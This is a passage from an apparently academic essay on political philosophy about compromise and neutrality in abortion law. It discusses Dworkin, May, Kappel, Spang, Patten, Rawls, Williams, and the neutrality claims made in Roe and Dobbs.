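Westmoreland (1991), in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism*, replies that Dworkin left room for integrity only by adopting an odd view of justice. On that view, if abortion is unjust, the state should use any law that keeps the number of abortions as low as possible. The same reasoning would require the state to convict an innocent person whenever that prevented more injustices than it caused. Elsewhere Dworkin held that everyone has a right to equal concern and respect, which rules out sacrificing one person to improve the total. A state that accepts this right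 can reject the birth-year law as unjust. If a state instead aimed only to minimise injustice, that single principle would support the law, so the law would not violate integrity.

The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second half is weaker because the two sides count different things as injustices. One side counts abortions, and the other counts cases where a woman could not get one. The aim of minimising injustice explains why each side might vote for the law, but it does not give the state a single definition of the injustice to minimise.

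Peters also thinks the law is wrong because it is unjust, but he gives a different reason. On his view, justice depends on why the state treats someone as it does, as well as on the outcome. A woman born in 1991 may get the treatment she deserves, but she gets it because of her birth year, which has nothing to do with whether she should be allowed an abortion. The law therefore treats every woman unjustly, even those who happen to get the treatment they deserve. Peters adds that people would mind much less if a legislature divided over hunting handed out licences at random. If inconsistency were itself the problem, the two laws should bother us equally.

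Dworkin might answer that birth year serves as a lottery, and that lotteries can be fair. But a lottery makes sense when there is not enough of something for everyone, as when two patients need the same kidney. The legislature faces no such shortage, because only disagreement stops it from either letting every woman have an abortion or protecting every foetus.

Splitting the cases may not produce more justice. Peters imagines that opinion divides 60% to 40% and that nobody knows which side is right. If the majority gets its way in 100 cases, the law will be just in all of them or none, which averages 50 if each side is equally likely to be right. If the legislature splits the cases in proportion to opinion, the law will be just in 60 or 40, which also averages 50. Anyone who thinks the majority is even slightly more likely to be right should therefore prefer to let it win. If the majority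 has a 70% chance of being right, letting it win yields 70 just cases on average, while splitting yields 54.

Splitting avoids the worst outcome. Peters seems too quick to dismiss a preference for safety as irrational when each side believes that the worst outcome is a grave wrong done to thousands of people.

Peters himself invents a harder case for his view. In it, women have two pregnancies on average, and the legislature allows each woman one abortion in her lifetime. If every woman wants the same number of abortions, no woman fares worse than another. Peters says the law is still unjust because it combines two contradictory principles, at least one of which must be wrong. But a complete ban or a complete permission may also rest on a wrong principle, and neither seems as peculiar as this law. It seems peculiar because nobody could explain to a woman why her first abortion was her right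 and her second is a crime. That is very close to Dworkin's complaint about integrity, so perhaps his complaint has merit, even though he chose a poor example to support it.

In *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*, Waldron (2019) judges Dworkin's wider case for integrity "by no means clear or compelling". Dworkin argued, through a long chain of necessary conditions, that the state may use force legitimately only in a community that respects the principles behind its past decisions. Waldron finds gaps in the argument and notes that Dworkin said less and less about it over the next twenty-five years. He still values integrity as a way to reconcile people to political defeat. He thinks winners should treat their victory as a principle that binds them too, and should also respect their opponents' past victories as binding principles.

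A majority that permits abortion because people have authority over their own bodies, for example, should be willing to consider the same principle when opponents of compulsory vaccination invoke it. The majority can argue that vaccination is different, but it can't simply drop the principle. The losers under the birth-year law can't make this kind of argument, because the law contains no principle for them to invoke.

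### When a week limit is a split

A limit based on weeks of pregnancy also allows some women to have an abortion and forbids others. Whether that makes it a checkerboard law depends on whether the difference between the cases matters. Peters gives the example of a ban with an exception for women whose lives are in danger. The ban treats women differently for a relevant reason, and its supporters can defend all of it with a single principle that weighs one life against another.

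Someone who thinks that the foetus's claim grows during pregnancy can defend a week limit in the same way, and so can someone who thinks, as Dworkin did, that a foetus has no interests until it is capable of consciousness. Both would want a limit even if everyone agreed with them. Simon May points out in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy* (2005) that a moderate position is not necessarily a compromise, because a person may hold it as the right answer. The exact week will be somewhat arbitrary, like a voting age of 18, but people who agree that the stage of pregnancy matters can also agree that a law needs a definite line.

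People at either end of the debate can support a limit based on weeks of pregnancy only as a compromise. If a foetus has a full right to life from conception, whether it is fourteen or sixteen weeks old matters no more than whether its mother was born in 1990 or 1991. If a woman's authority over her body settles the question throughout pregnancy, the number of weeks is equally irrelevant. So when a fifteen-week law wins every pairwise vote, as it did in one of the earlier examples, some of the people who vote for it may see it as a matter of principle and the rest as a checkerboard.

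One way to tell whether a supporter defends a limit on principle or only as a midpoint between the two camps is to ask what would make her change it. The political philosopher Colin Bird proposed viability, on the grounds that neither conception nor birth could win support from both camps. That reason would lose its force if one camp shrank. Other people defend viability because a doctor can then end the pregnancy without ending the foetus's life. If better incubators saved younger foetuses, these supporters would want an earlier limit. Someone who only wants a midpoint would want a new limit after an election.

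Even as a split, a week limit is better than the birth-year law in one respect. It gives every woman some time to decide, at least on paper, and does not divide women into two groups at birth. But the middle is hard to find. Most abortions take place early, so a limit halfway through pregnancy would leave most of them legal, and opponents would have conceded nearly everything. A limit at six weeks, when many women do not yet know they are pregnant, would do roughly the reverse.

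### Is disagreement a reason to give way?

Suppose a politician changes her policy on late abortions because an opponent convinces her that it is too permissive. She has corrected her view, and she would keep the new policy even without opposition. She would be compromising only if she still thought the old policy was morally better and accepted the new one because other people disagreed with her.

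May distinguishes two kinds of reason to compromise. A pragmatic reason appeals to something the disagreement threatens. Without a concession, for example, the politician may lose the vote, or the dispute may become violent. Such reasons can be morally very serious. A principled reason would come from the disagreement itself, and would apply even if she could get everything she wanted without losing anything. Many political philosophers think that disagreement with reasonable opponents gives us principled reasons to compromise, but May thinks it never does.

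To test the idea, May imagines Jane, whose party has just won a decisive election. She wants women to have a right to abortion for any reason during the first two trimesters, enforceable by the courts. She also wants public funding from ordinary taxes, no compulsory counselling or waiting periods, and a state that takes no position on whether abortion is wrong. May assumes for the sake of argument that this is the best policy, because he is asking what follows from disagreement alone. A politician who doubts the policy on its merits should correct it for that reason. May accepts that if the pro-life view were right, a pro-life majority would have no principled reason to permit elective abortion either.

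### The question of who pays

Few advocates of compromise say exactly what Jane should give up, but George Sher did. He proposed that abortion should remain legal but that the state should not pay for it. The Hyde Amendment is an example. Since 1977 it has barred federal funding for most abortions under Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Like Galeotti, Sher argued that public funding requires more than tolerance from opponents. He also denied that women have a right to state-provided abortions, and thought the state could help them through support for struggling mothers and a good adoption programme.

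May replies that every public programme makes some people pay for what they oppose. Pacifists who think that all war is mass slaughter still pay for the army. If their moral objections don't entitle them to cuts in defence spending, it is hard to see why objections to abortion should entitle opponents to cuts in abortion funding. He also thinks that Sher underestimates the burden on poor women. He cites a 1999 study of North Carolina, where abortion funding was available at some times and not at others. When there was none, 37% of the women who would otherwise have had an abortion gave birth.

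Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson rejected Sher's proposal too, because a state that pays for childbirth but not abortion puts enormous pressure on poor women. They suggested drawing the money only from taxpayers who support abortion rights. May finds three versions of this in their discussion:

- Opponents could get a tax exemption. Gutmann and Thompson themselves reject this as unfair to everyone else.
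- Supporters could make extra donations. May thinks that this is unfair in the same way, since if justice requires the funding, everybody should share the cost.
- Supporters could direct part of the tax they already owe to abortion. Nobody would pay more than before.

May answers that the last proposal changes nothing. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 50 supporters and 50 opponents each pay $100 in tax, and the state spends $200 of the $10,000 on abortion. Under ordinary funding, each side contributes $100 to abortion and $4,900 to everything else. Under the proposal, supporters contribute $200 to abortion and $4,800 to everything else, while opponents contribute $5,000 to everything else. The state still spends $200 on abortion, and the opponents' extra $100 for everything else replaces the $100 that supporters moved to abortion.

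That seems right about the accounts, though some opponents might still care where their own money goes. May is less convincing when he argues against the general idea that the state should spare people from taking part in what they believe is murder. He says complicity matters only if the act really is wrong, and that sincerely believing it is wrong doesn't entitle anyone to special treatment. But Britain's 1967 Abortion Act lets doctors and nurses refuse to take part in abortions, and many people who see nothing wrong with abortion think this is right. May could defend the rule on practical grounds, since unwilling doctors may be bad at the job, but most of its supporters would probably say they owe doctors this exemption.

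### Four arguments for meeting halfway

May then considers four more general arguments for compromise. One is that the question is complex, so Jane might be wrong, and perhaps a compromise is the proper way to admit it. May answers that the compromise might be wrong too. If Jane is unsure whether abortion should be legal until the end of the second trimester, she can be no more certain about a limit at the end of the first, which she thinks is worse. She should listen for arguments that show she is mistaken, but until she hears one, the mere possibility of error gives her no reason to choose a different policy.

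Others say that Jane must compromise out of respect for her opponents. May separates the respect we owe everyone as a person from the esteem we have for people who think carefully and act in good faith. If Jane's policy violated the respect owed to everyone, it would be unjust and she should correct it. She can show esteem by answering her opponents' arguments properly, avoiding insults and working with them on other issues. Opponents may find it a little cold that she hears them out politely and then does what she always intended, but we respect many people whose advice we don't take.

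According to the argument from accommodation, a democratic government should represent all its citizens, including those who lost. May agrees that the government should include them in debates and consultations, but he denies that the law itself has to contain a sample of everybody's views. Jane's party put the policy in its manifesto and won, and diluting the policy would not make it more democratic.

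Finally, Gutmann and Thompson appeal to reciprocity. Laws bind everyone, so people should propose terms that others can accept. May thinks this confuses fair terms with terms that everyone can accept on moral grounds. In his view, terms can be fair because everyone who cooperates benefits properly from them, even if some people reject the result on moral grounds. For example, a rich man may sincerely object to a fair tax. May also claims that Jane's policy meets a stricter test, that reasonable people could accept it without changing their deepest moral beliefs. This is his least convincing claim about abortion, because someone who thinks the foetus has a full right to life could hardly accept the policy without giving up that belief or setting it aside.

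### Three replies

Critics reject different premises of May's argument. The philosopher Daniel Weinstock denies that Jane's victory gives her the mandate May assumes, because real democratic institutions always fall short of democratic ideals. In some electoral systems, for example, a party with 40% of the votes can win 60% of the seats, and its leaders might then owe something to the majority who voted for others. May could reply that the unfairness lies in the election and has little to do with disagreement about abortion. That unfairness is still a principled reason to concede something, and it applies to most actual governments.

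Weinstock also argues that compromise shows respect for people who reason as well as we do, expresses a desirable kind of democratic community, and often has better consequences. May would call the last reason pragmatic. The two disagree about whether courtesy is enough to show respect.

Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, argues that doubt does affect what Jane should do. Kappel accepts May's point that doubt alone does not make a compromise more attractive. But people who lose confidence in a moral belief should give less weight to the considerations it supports, so the values they share with their opponents count for relatively more. Those shared values may include a concern to accommodate one another.

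In Kappel's example, Betty thinks the early foetus has the moral standing of an adult, and Adele thinks it has none. Both care about women's autonomy and health. When Betty learns that Adele, who is just as thoughtful, disagrees with her, her confidence falls from 90% to 60%. Suppose she would give the foetus's life a weight of 10 if she were certain, and gives autonomy and health a combined weight of 7. Kappel supplies the percentages but not the weights. If Betty discounts in proportion to her confidence, the foetus's life counted for 9 before, so she supported a ban. It now counts for 6, so she no longer does. Betty should rely less on the foetus's claim when she decides, but this does not mean the claim itself is weaker.

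Kappel acknowledges that this looks partly like a change of mind, which May would call correction, but thinks the label matters little. A more serious problem is that Adele hardly has to change her position. Betty's contested belief gives her a reason for a ban, and doubt weakens that reason. Adele's contested belief is that no such reason exists. She may become less sure of this while still thinking that Betty is almost certainly wrong, and her doubt then weakens none of her own reasons.

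An opponent of abortion could also say that both women agree that killing an innocent person is gravely wrong, but disagree about whether a woman's authority over her body ever justifies it. If she describes the dispute this way, doubt would count against Adele. Kappel's principle may be sound, but two people must agree on what they share before they can apply it together.

May barely defends the premise that disagreement cannot change what is right, all things considered, and Andersen denies it. *What does morality require when we disagree?* (2019) starts from the fact that we have a principled reason to accept democratic decisions we think are mistaken. Andersen argues that we can have such a reason only if disagreement can affect what we ought to do. If it can, it could also give us a principled reason to compromise. When people disagree about justice, they have some reason to use a procedure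 such as compromising, voting, delegating to experts or tossing a coin.

This is a good argument against May's claim that principled compromise is impossible, but it does little to change Jane's situation. If she has a reason to use one of these procedures, she has already done so by winning a vote. Her opponents would need to show that the vote was not enough. Weinstock gives them one way to do that, but none of the replies shows that she must give up part of what she won in a fair election on this issue.

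### Concessions in proportion to stakes

People compromise whether or not they have a duty to, and we can still ask whether the terms are fair. McMahon's standard is equal concession. The political theorist Friderike Spang proposes instead that concessions should depend on what is at stake for each party, so that the party with more at stake gives up less. This idea resembles Broome's proportional satisfaction of claims, but it applies to the parties making the agreement.

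Spang gives the example of Ann and Bert, who disagree about abortion. Ann has worked for the feminist movement for years, and abortion rights are part of who she is. Bert, who recently retired and has begun to take an interest in politics, is appalled by the idea that abortion is murder. They explain their reasons to each other, agree on how much each has at stake, and then work out what each should concede. Spang stipulates that Ann has more at stake than Bert, but doesn't claim that real supporters of abortion rights have more at stake than real opponents.

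Spang gives no formula, but we can work one out. Suppose Ann wants abortion to be legal up to 24 weeks and Bert wants a complete ban, so they have a gap of 24 weeks to divide.

| Stakes, Ann to Bert | Ann gives up | Bert gives up | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 6 weeks | 18 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 1 to 1 | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 1 to 3 | 18 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |

Spang thinks ordinary bargaining tends to get this backwards, because a negotiator with a good alternative can hold out for more but usually has less at stake. Ann and Bert should therefore deliberate, by which Spang means exchanging reasons to understand each other, and not haggle at any stage.

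The arithmetic gives two different limits if Ann and Bert disagree about the stakes. Ann thinks she has three times as much at stake, because the law could take control of her body. Bert thinks his side has three times as much at stake, because it speaks for those who will die. The limit would be 18 weeks by her figures and 6 by his. They could settle on the average, 12 weeks, but then Bert could gain by exaggerating, much as Zaire could by claiming the whole pie. If he had said eleven times as much, his figure would have been 2 weeks and the average 10. More discussion may help them understand why they differ, but it doesn't give them a common scale for measuring the stakes.

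It is also unclear whose stakes should count. Spang includes people's values as well as their interests, and gives a value more weight if it is central to someone's identity or sense of justice. This favours people who have built their lives around a cause. Bert came to the issue late, but if he is right that abortion is murder, it does not matter when he noticed. A passer-by who sees a stranger drowning has little at stake personally, but nobody thinks he should concede more for that reason. May similarly argues against Sher that measuring the strength of people's emotions is never very useful in political theory. If we count the foetus's stakes instead of Bert's, we return to the question Ann and Bert could not settle.

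Concessions are also hard to measure. In the first row of the table, Bert gives up 18 weeks and Ann gives up 6, a ratio of three to one in weeks. But because most abortions take place early, Bert has given up nearly all the protection he wanted. Ann's concession affects fewer women, though some of them may be in the most desperate circumstances. Opening positions also matter. If Ann had begun by demanding legal abortion for all 40 weeks, the same ratio would have produced a limit of 30 weeks.

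Spang's standard works better where the two sides can agree on the stakes. A doctor who believes that abortion is killing has a lot at stake in not performing one. If another willing doctor is nearby, the patient has little at stake. Both sides could accept that the first doctor may refuse but should promptly tell the patient where to go, although some doctors object even to telling her. If the nearest willing doctor is a day's journey away, the patient has much more at stake, and the doctor should concede more. Ann and Bert could discuss this case usefully without agreeing on whether abortion should be legal.

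### What each side could accept

Writers on both sides have said which compromises they would accept. Pope John Paul II taught that abortion is always the killing of an innocent human being. In *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), he nonetheless wrote that a legislator may vote for a more restrictive law that still permits some abortions, if the legislator cannot overturn the existing permissive law and is well known to oppose all abortion. He regarded such a vote as limiting the law's harm, not as approving of what remains legal.

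May supported abortion rights and was writing when opponents of those rights held power in Washington. He said it would be far better if the opponents accepted a compromise that kept *Roe v. Wade*, even if it also kept the Hyde Amendment or waiting periods. He did not believe in principled compromise, but he saw a pragmatic reason for progressives to keep praising it. He noticed the irony of recommending a principle insincerely.

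Both writers accept a law as an improvement on something worse, but not as a fair place to stop. John Paul II's legislator could vote for a 15-week limit if the existing limit was 24 weeks, but not if abortion was already illegal. Jane could accept the same limit in place of a ban, but not after her side had won decisively. The ethicist Martin Benjamin, who favoured a first-trimester limit, doubted that many religious opponents of abortion could be brought to agree to it in good conscience "without changing them into different people". He still hoped that philosophers and politicians could find a way to solve this problem.

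Some compromises may be too bad to accept even as improvements. May contrasts the arrangement before South Africa's 1994 election, which guaranteed larger parties seats in the cabinet, with the American compromises of 1820 and 1850, which allowed slavery to spread. He thinks the South African arrangement required a sacrifice but violated no basic principle of democracy, while the American compromises were morally unacceptable even if opponents of slavery had no way to prevent them. Committed people on both sides of the abortion dispute will think most proposed compromises are more like the ones over slavery.

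People who compromise can still treat each other unfairly afterwards. May notes that a compromise can bind the parties even if they made it for purely pragmatic reasons. When Aleksandra Leo called the restoration of Poland's old abortion law a first step, she did not deceive her opponents, who could vote knowing that she would ask for more. If she had won their votes by promising to leave the restored law alone, and had then campaigned to change it, they would have had a valid complaint regardless of who was right about abortion.

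## Judge a claim of neutrality

People who campaign for a law or negotiate a compromise usually admit that they have a side, but judges, civil servants and the makers of chatbots often claim to be neutral. To test that claim, we need to know which kind of neutrality they mean. An institution can be neutral in its reasons, in how it treats the sides, or in its effects on them, and it can achieve one of these while failing at the others.

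### Reasons, treatment and effects

The political theorist Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguishes three ways a state can be neutral between "conceptions of the good", or people's ideas of how to live well. Its reasons are neutral if it does not act because it thinks one way of life is better than another, or in order to make one more successful. Its policies are neutral in their effects if they leave no way of life better or worse off than its rivals, measured against some suitable baseline. Its treatment is neutral if it helps or hinders each way of life equally.

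Patten thinks neutral reasons are too easy to find. Officials might establish a national church only because they expect it to make people more willing to obey the law, without any opinion on whether the religion is true. Their reason is neutral, but establishing a church is a very clear case of favouritism. Patten also thinks neutral effects are too hard to achieve, because even basic freedoms make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to survive, and few liberals think the state owes compensation for this.

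Patten therefore prefers neutral treatment. Suppose a council opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. If hundreds of people want softball and only a few want cricket, the cricketers may never get a game, but the council has given them the same rights as everyone else.

A policy on abortion can also pass one test and fail another:

| Policy | Neutral reasons? | Equal treatment? | Equal effects? |
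|---|---|---|---|
| A state bans abortion solely to raise the birth rate | Yes | No | No |
| A council rents its hall to both campaigns at the same price, though only one can easily afford it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A council does the same because the mayor hopes it will help the pro-life campaign | No | Yes | No |
| A state gives each campaign whatever it needs to win as many new supporters as the other | Yes | No | Yes |

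The legislators in the first row need no opinion about the foetus or the value of motherhood. That will not comfort a woman who has to continue her pregnancy. It should not reassure opponents of abortion much either, because the same legislators would presumably encourage abortion if the country became overcrowded.

People sometimes call a permissive abortion law neutral because it forces nobody to have an abortion and lets each woman follow her own beliefs. This resembles a strategy that Patten calls privatisation, in which the state sets general rules and otherwise neither helps nor hinders anyone's way of life. Privatisation works well for sport. Patten thinks it unfair to tax everyone for an expensive lacrosse ground that only some people want, and lacrosse fans can hardly claim that going without one leaves a victim unprotected. Opponents of abortion do claim that a permissive law leaves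 a victim, the fetus, unprotected, so they are asking for more than the freedom to live without abortion themselves.

Patten argues that the state should be neutral because everyone should have a fair opportunity to live by their own values. He adds that the state owes no neutrality to values that would deny others this opportunity. Both sides of the abortion dispute could use this exception, so we cannot apply it until we know who counts as "others". A supporter of abortion rights can say that her opponents want to deny women this opportunity, and an opponent can say that abortion permanently denies it to the foetus.

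This does not refute Patten, who says openly that his idea of neutrality rests on values that aren't neutral. He also thinks that neutrality is important but that other considerations can outweigh it. So an abortion law isn't unfair merely because it isn't neutral, just as the law against burglary isn't unfair merely because it favors householders over burglars.

### Rawls and public reason

Rawls looked for neutrality in the reasons citizens give one another. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he assumed that people in a free society will always disagree about religion and philosophy, however intelligent and sincere they are. But they live under the same laws, which the state backs with force. A Catholic majority that imposed a law for reasons only Catholics could accept would not be treating other citizens as free and equal, and neither would a utilitarian majority that relied on purely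 utilitarian reasons.

Rawls called such wide-ranging systems of belief "comprehensive doctrines". Under his ideal of public reason, citizens deciding constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice should be able to defend their position with political values, such as freedom, equality and fair cooperation, that all reasonable citizens could accept. Reasonable citizens, for Rawls, are willing to propose and keep to fair terms of cooperation, and they accept that free people will go on disagreeing.

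Arrell (2019) explains in *Public Reason and Abortion* that the duty to follow public reason is moral, not legal. Citizens may quote scripture in a political debate, provided that in due course they offer public reasons for the same policy. The ideal is meant to be fair because everyone accepts the same restraint. Citizens can keep their faith or philosophy, but they may not use it as the only justification for coercing people who reject it.

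The ideal works only if political values are enough to answer the questions that citizens face. Rawls thought they nearly always were, and in a footnote he used abortion as an example. He named three values: due respect for human life, the orderly reproduction of society over time, and the equality of women as citizens. He believed that "any reasonable balance" of these would give women a qualified right to abortion in the first trimester, because women's equality outweighs the other values at that stage. The entry *Abortion* (2015) in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* adds that he considered doctrines denying this right "to that extent unreasonable".

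The footnote angered opponents of abortion, and Rawls later qualified it. He said it expressed his opinion, and that "an opinion is not an argument". He also repeated that a doctrine could be reasonable as a whole even if it led to an unreasonable conclusion on one issue. He referred readers to a 1995 article by Thomson for a fuller treatment of the three values.

In *Justice and the Fetus*, Shaw (2011) quotes another remark by Rawls, that opponents of abortion need not have abortions themselves and can accept that the right is part of legitimate law. Shaw thinks this would sound ludicrous with "homicide" in place of "abortion". That is a little unfair to Rawls, who was explaining why opponents should not resist the law by force, and many of them agree that they shouldn't. But the substitution does show that his advice is much easier to follow for someone who already doubts that abortion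 is homicide.

### Can public reason settle the question?

Many critics think Rawls could not have reached his conclusion from political values alone, because citizens need a view of a foetus's moral status to decide how much respect its life is due. They get such views from their religions and philosophies. According to the legal philosopher Robert George, whom Shaw quotes, Rawls covertly relied on the kind of belief he had told everyone else to leave out.

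Shaw supports this by comparing abortion with murder. When we prohibit murder, we don't weigh respect for the victim's life against the murderer's equality. Rawls was willing to weigh the foetus's life against other values, so he must already have assumed that the foetus is not a person like the rest of us. Shaw says he only wants to expose this assumption, not to argue for the pro-life side.

The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman suggested that claims about the moral status of the foetus should give way because they are controversial, while it is uncontroversially bad to force a woman to stay pregnant. Shaw replies that a fundamentalist in a society of fundamentalists could use the same argument against women, by saying that women's equal status is controversial and a man's right to obedience is not. The reply works because what is uncontroversial depends on whom you ask.

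These critics conclude that public reason gives no answer on abortion. Their conclusion depends on the premise that respect for human life belongs among the political values but is too vague to apply without a comprehensive doctrine. Jeremy Williams (2016), in *Public Reason and Prenatal Moral Status*, rejects that premise. He thinks that public reason does give a clear answer, and one that hardly anybody wants:

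1. Citizens may rely only on values that all reasonable citizens share.
2. Rawls defined reasonable citizens by their commitment to freedom, equality, fair cooperation and public reason itself.
3. These values concern persons. For political purposes, Rawls thought of a person as someone able to take part in social cooperation, which a foetus cannot do at any stage.
4. Someone can hold all these values and still deny that we owe respect to human beings who are not yet persons in this sense. Respect for human life, as Rawls used the phrase, is therefore not a shared value.
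5. Citizens must give no weight to claims about the foetus's moral status. In practice, this has the same result as assuming that it has none.
6. Nothing on the foetus's behalf then counts against the woman's freedom and equality, so abortion should be legal with little or no restriction until birth.

Williams considers whether other public reasons could restore the usual limits. Society needs new members, but that would equally justify restricting contraception. Williams finds no evidence for the claim that abortion weakens respect for life in general. Restricting abortion to prevent unrest would reward people for threatening it. There may be better arguments for banning sex-selective abortion or giving fathers a say. But a person who objects to abortion at eight months is normally concerned about the foetus, and letting the father object would not satisfy her.

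Williams offers this argument as a criticism of Rawls, not a defence of unrestricted abortion. His conclusion depends mainly on the fourth step. If reasonable citizens were defined as also respecting some human life before birth, the foetus would count for something.

A rule can also treat both sides equally but affect them unequally. On Williams's account, public reason forbids citizens to argue either that the foetus has full moral status or that it has none. This rule applies to everyone, but it weakens the case against abortion far more than the case for it. Opponents lose their main argument, while supporters can still appeal to women's freedom and equality.

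Arrell accepts much of this argument but disagrees about when political personhood begins. Rawls believed that young children have rights as future citizens, though they, like foetuses, cannot yet take part in social cooperation. Williams thinks Rawls could include young children by saying that people join society at birth. Arrell replies by comparing two cases. A baby is born at 22 weeks and survives in intensive care. A foetus still in the womb at 23 weeks is aborted because it is unwanted. It seems arbitrary to protect the first and not the second, which is older and more developed.

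Arrell also points out that most liberal democracies with abortion on request do not allow it for healthy foetuses after viability. He concludes that reasonable citizens can agree to treat viable foetuses as members of society. Respect for human life then counts from viability onwards and can justify a ban on elective abortion. Before viability, Williams's argument still applies, so women's equality prevails. This supports Rawls's right to abortion in the first trimester and extends it well beyond that.

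Arrell's conclusion depends on the premise that reasonable citizens agree about viable foetuses but not about younger ones. His own arguments make that premise hard to maintain. If a premature baby counts because it will become a citizen, so should a twelve-week foetus, which will normally become one too. Arrell also quotes a passage from *A Theory of Justice* under which any being with the capacity for moral personality, "whether or not it is yet developed", is owed full protection. According to Shaw, the legal philosopher John Finnis took the same passage to cover embryos.

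The laws of most democracies are also weak evidence of what every reasonable citizen must accept. Some American states set no time limit on abortion, and it would be odd to say that their legislators had abandoned liberal democracy. Arrell admits that viability is morally arbitrary but thinks a political line needs only agreement, and people who want an earlier line, or none, have not agreed to viability.

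### Two ways to avoid the question of status

Some defenders of abortion rights try to avoid deciding the foetus's status. In *Abortion and the Limits of Political Liberalism*, Henrik Friberg-Fernros (2010) argues that neither of the usual ways of doing this works within public reason. To make his case harder, he grants Rawls's claim that it is unreasonable to deny women a first-trimester abortion.

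One defence starts from uncertainty. In the 1995 article that Rawls recommended, Thomson argued that nobody has a conclusive reason either to give a fertilised egg a right to life or to deny it one. She concluded that the side wanting to restrict women's liberty by force should lose. Lawrence Torcello similarly argued that caution favours respecting the woman's choice, because we know she is a person and are unsure about the foetus. Friberg-Fernros replies that both take a position on contested doctrines. Thomson contradicts everyone who thinks the question has a conclusive answer, including people who are sure that a fertilised egg has no rights. Torcello would permit abortion until birth, which contradicts people who think protection should grow during pregnancy.

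This seems too strict. A juror who votes to acquit for lack of proof contradicts a prosecutor who thinks the proof was conclusive, but she does not need her own theory of the crime. Thomson's argument is more vulnerable in its premise that the burden of proof falls on those who would restrict liberty. An opponent could place the burden on those who would end a life, as we would if a hunter were unsure whether he was aiming at a deer or a person.

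The other defence is the violinist argument, that abortion can be permissible even if the foetus has a full right to life. Friberg-Fernros tests it on pregnancies that result from rape or threaten the woman's life, where the case for abortion is strongest. He argues that even here a legislator must take a position on two disputed principles. One is that killing is worse than letting someone die. The other, the doctrine of double effect, is that it can be permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but does not intend. For instance, a doctor who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb foresees the foetus's death but does not intend it. People who accept these principles will permit fewer abortions, and fewer methods of abortion, than people who reject them.

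His conclusion depends on the premise that a law's justification must not conflict with any reasonable comprehensive doctrine. Hardly any abortion law could meet that standard, and a ban with exceptions could not. Friberg-Fernros sees the difficulty and suggests that citizens treat avoiding contested beliefs as an aim rather than a strict duty, and choose the least disputable premises they can find. This is more realistic, but the two sides would still have to agree on which premises those are.

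### How *Roe* and *Dobbs* claimed neutrality

The US Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in *Roe v. Wade*, when it struck down a Texas law that made abortion a crime except to save the woman's life. The justices did not rule on when life begins, but they held that a state could not override a pregnant woman's rights "by adopting one theory of life". They left the decision to the woman and her doctor before viability, although states could regulate abortion after the first trimester to protect her health. After viability, states could ban abortion except when her life or health was at risk.

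Opponents of the ruling had a good argument that the Court had taken sides. One could present the ruling as neutral, since it stopped the state from imposing a contested belief and let each woman follow her own. But a state that may not act on the belief that an early foetus is a person has to write its laws as if the foetus were not one. Williams makes the same point about public reason. The justices said that states had an important interest in protecting potential life, but decided that this interest could not justify a ban before viability.

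The Court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs*, a case about Mississippi's ban on most abortions after 15 weeks. The majority opinion, reprinted in Barnett and Blackman's *Constitutional Law* (2022), begins by describing three sincere views: that abortion ends an innocent life, that any regulation invades a woman's rights, and that the law should allow abortion only in some circumstances. Chief Justice Roberts wanted to uphold Mississippi's law without deciding whether to overrule *Roe*, as the National Constitution Center notes.

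Justice Kavanaugh (2022), in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, made the most explicit claim of neutrality. He acknowledged that both sides have weighty interests and that one must prevail at any given point in a pregnancy. But he thought the Court's task was to say what the Constitution requires, not which interest should prevail. The Constitution's text does not mention abortion, though the Court protects some unmentioned rights if they are deeply rooted in American history. Kavanaugh thought abortion was not one of them, because most states largely prohibited it in 1868, when the Fourteenth Amendment began to protect liberty from the states. He concluded that the Constitution is neutral on abortion, so the Court must be "scrupulously neutral" too and leave the issue to the people and their representatives.

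Some opponents of abortion had asked the Court to hold that the Constitution prohibits it throughout the country. Kavanaugh rejected that as firmly as he rejected a constitutional right to abortion, and added that states could not stop their residents from travelling to another state for an abortion. If neutrality means refusing to impose either side's policy on the whole country, he was neutral.

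The three dissenting justices in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan (2022), understood neutrality differently. They asked whether the Court would be neutral if it let New York and California ban all the guns they wanted, or let each state decide whether to restrict church attendance. Kavanaugh could answer that the Constitution mentions guns and religion, but the dissenters anticipated this and also asked about contraception and same-sex marriage, which the Constitution does not mention. In their view, a court is neutral about a right when it protects that right against everybody, and a court that removes a right women have held for fifty years sides with the states that want to stop them from exercising it.

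These examples show that leaving a matter to the states isn't always neutral, but they don't show that abortion belongs on the list. An opponent of abortion could add the foetus's right to life and complain that the Court failed to protect it against all comers. The dissenters would have to reply that the Constitution protects one right and not the other, which is a claim about the Constitution rather than about neutrality.

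The dissenters also noticed how the majority avoided the subject of foetal status. The majority could have said that *Roe* undervalued the foetus's life, but then it could hardly have claimed to be neutral. Instead, it held that the Fourteenth Amendment does not protect a woman's choice to have an abortion, because the law did not protect that choice in the nineteenth century. This let the majority avoid saying anything about the foetus, but only by rejecting the woman's constitutional claim.

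### Was history a neutral test?

The case for neutrality in *Dobbs* depends heavily on history. If judges only have to look up what earlier generations protected, their own opinions about abortion should not matter. Ziegler replies in *The History of Neutrality* (2024) that judges and political movements have long disagreed about how to use history, and that the majority chose one of two competing approaches.

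Justice Harlan took a flexible approach to tradition in a 1961 dissent about married couples' use of contraception. He thought judges should consult the nation's traditions, including those it had broken away from, because tradition is "a living thing". In 1977, four justices used this approach to protect Inez Moore, a grandmother raising two grandsons in a household that did not meet her city's definition of a family. The other approach treats tradition as fixed and, according to Ziegler, grew out of efforts in the 1980s to bring anti-abortion lawyers and the wider conservative legal movement together.

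Ziegler's history counts against the idea that the majority merely followed the past, because both approaches already existed and a judge needed some further reason to choose between them. But the origin of a legal test does not show that it is wrong. Feminists and civil libertarians also had political reasons for preferring the flexible version, and a judge might sincerely choose the fixed one because it gives judges less freedom.

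The dissenters objected that the men who ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868 did not regard women as full and equal citizens. Defenders of the majority can answer that an old law remains law until someone changes it, and that women now vote. These may be good reasons to follow the law of 1868, but they don't make it neutral between men and women.

### Neutral compared with what?

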